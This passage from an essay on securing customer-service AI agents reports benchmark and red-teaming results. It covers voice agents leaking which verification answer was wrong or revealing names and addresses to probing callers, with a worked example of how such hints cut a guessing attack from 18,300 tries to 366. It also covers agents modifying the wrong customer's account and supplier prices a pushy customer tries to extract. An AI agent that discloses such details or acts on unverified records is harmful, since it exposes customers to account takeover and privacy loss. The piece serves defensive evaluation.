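Models have become much better at recognising obvious tricks, so a company might hope to keep the first design and wait for a model that reliably refuses people like Tom. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) made 3,300 simulated phone calls to 11 voice agents working for a fictional bank. The agents had written instructions to verify callers before revealing or changing anything. They passed all 33 calls in which the caller invoked a branch manager to get past the check, and 32 of 33 in which the caller claimed to be a bank employee and applied pressure.

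The agents did much worse with callers who probed for information. They passed only 13 of 33 calls in which the caller tried to find out which answer had been wrong, and 11 of 33 in which the caller tried to get a name or address. By revealing such details, an agent could help the caller pass the check next time, even if it refused to do anything with the account.

An agent that tells callers which answer is wrong can make security questions much easier to guess. Suppose a bank asks for a customer's birthday and postcode, and a caller knows that the postcode is one of 50. Without hints, he may have to try 366 × 50 = 18,300 combinations. If the agent tells him whether each answer is right, he can search for both at once and needs at most 366 attempts. A server could lock the account after three failed attempts, even if he spread them across separate calls.

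More than half of the 11 agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, so agents built on stronger models might disclose less confidential information. The researchers' employer runs the test platform, and a single AI model graded the calls, with no human judgements to check its grades against. Despite these limitations, the gap between the two kinds of call is large enough to take seriously.

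The most encouraging recent result for companies comes from a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three models on ordinary office and customer-service tasks. In one set of six scenarios, half of them customer support, one model handled data safely in all 60 runs, while the other two did so in 31 and 33. But 60 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 5% (1 − 0.05^(1/60)), and the tests didn't include deliberate attacks. On six other scenarios, the same model was fully safe in only 33 of the 55 runs it finished.

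*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) found that tests with cooperative users can make airline and retail agents look safer than they are. A company that tests its chatbot on friendly staff may therefore learn little about how it handles customers who try to misuse it.

Better judgement also can't make up for a lookup that returns the wrong person's record. Zhao and colleagues ran two of the newest models on 40 of their shop tasks with the lookup that returns only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, the models changed that customer's account in about one conversation in five. In separate tests where the tool reported a second match, the newest models always looked for it and then stopped. In the 40 shop tasks, the tool gave no sign of a second match, so the models had no indication that the record might be the wrong one.

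A login limits whose record the chatbot may fetch, but a customer's own record can contain things she isn't supposed to see. In one of Baek and colleagues' scenarios, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order asks who the supplier is and what the shop paid. She is entitled to ask about her order, so the server would release the order record. To keep the supplier's price from her, the shop has to leave that field out of what the tool returns or rely on the model not to reveal it.
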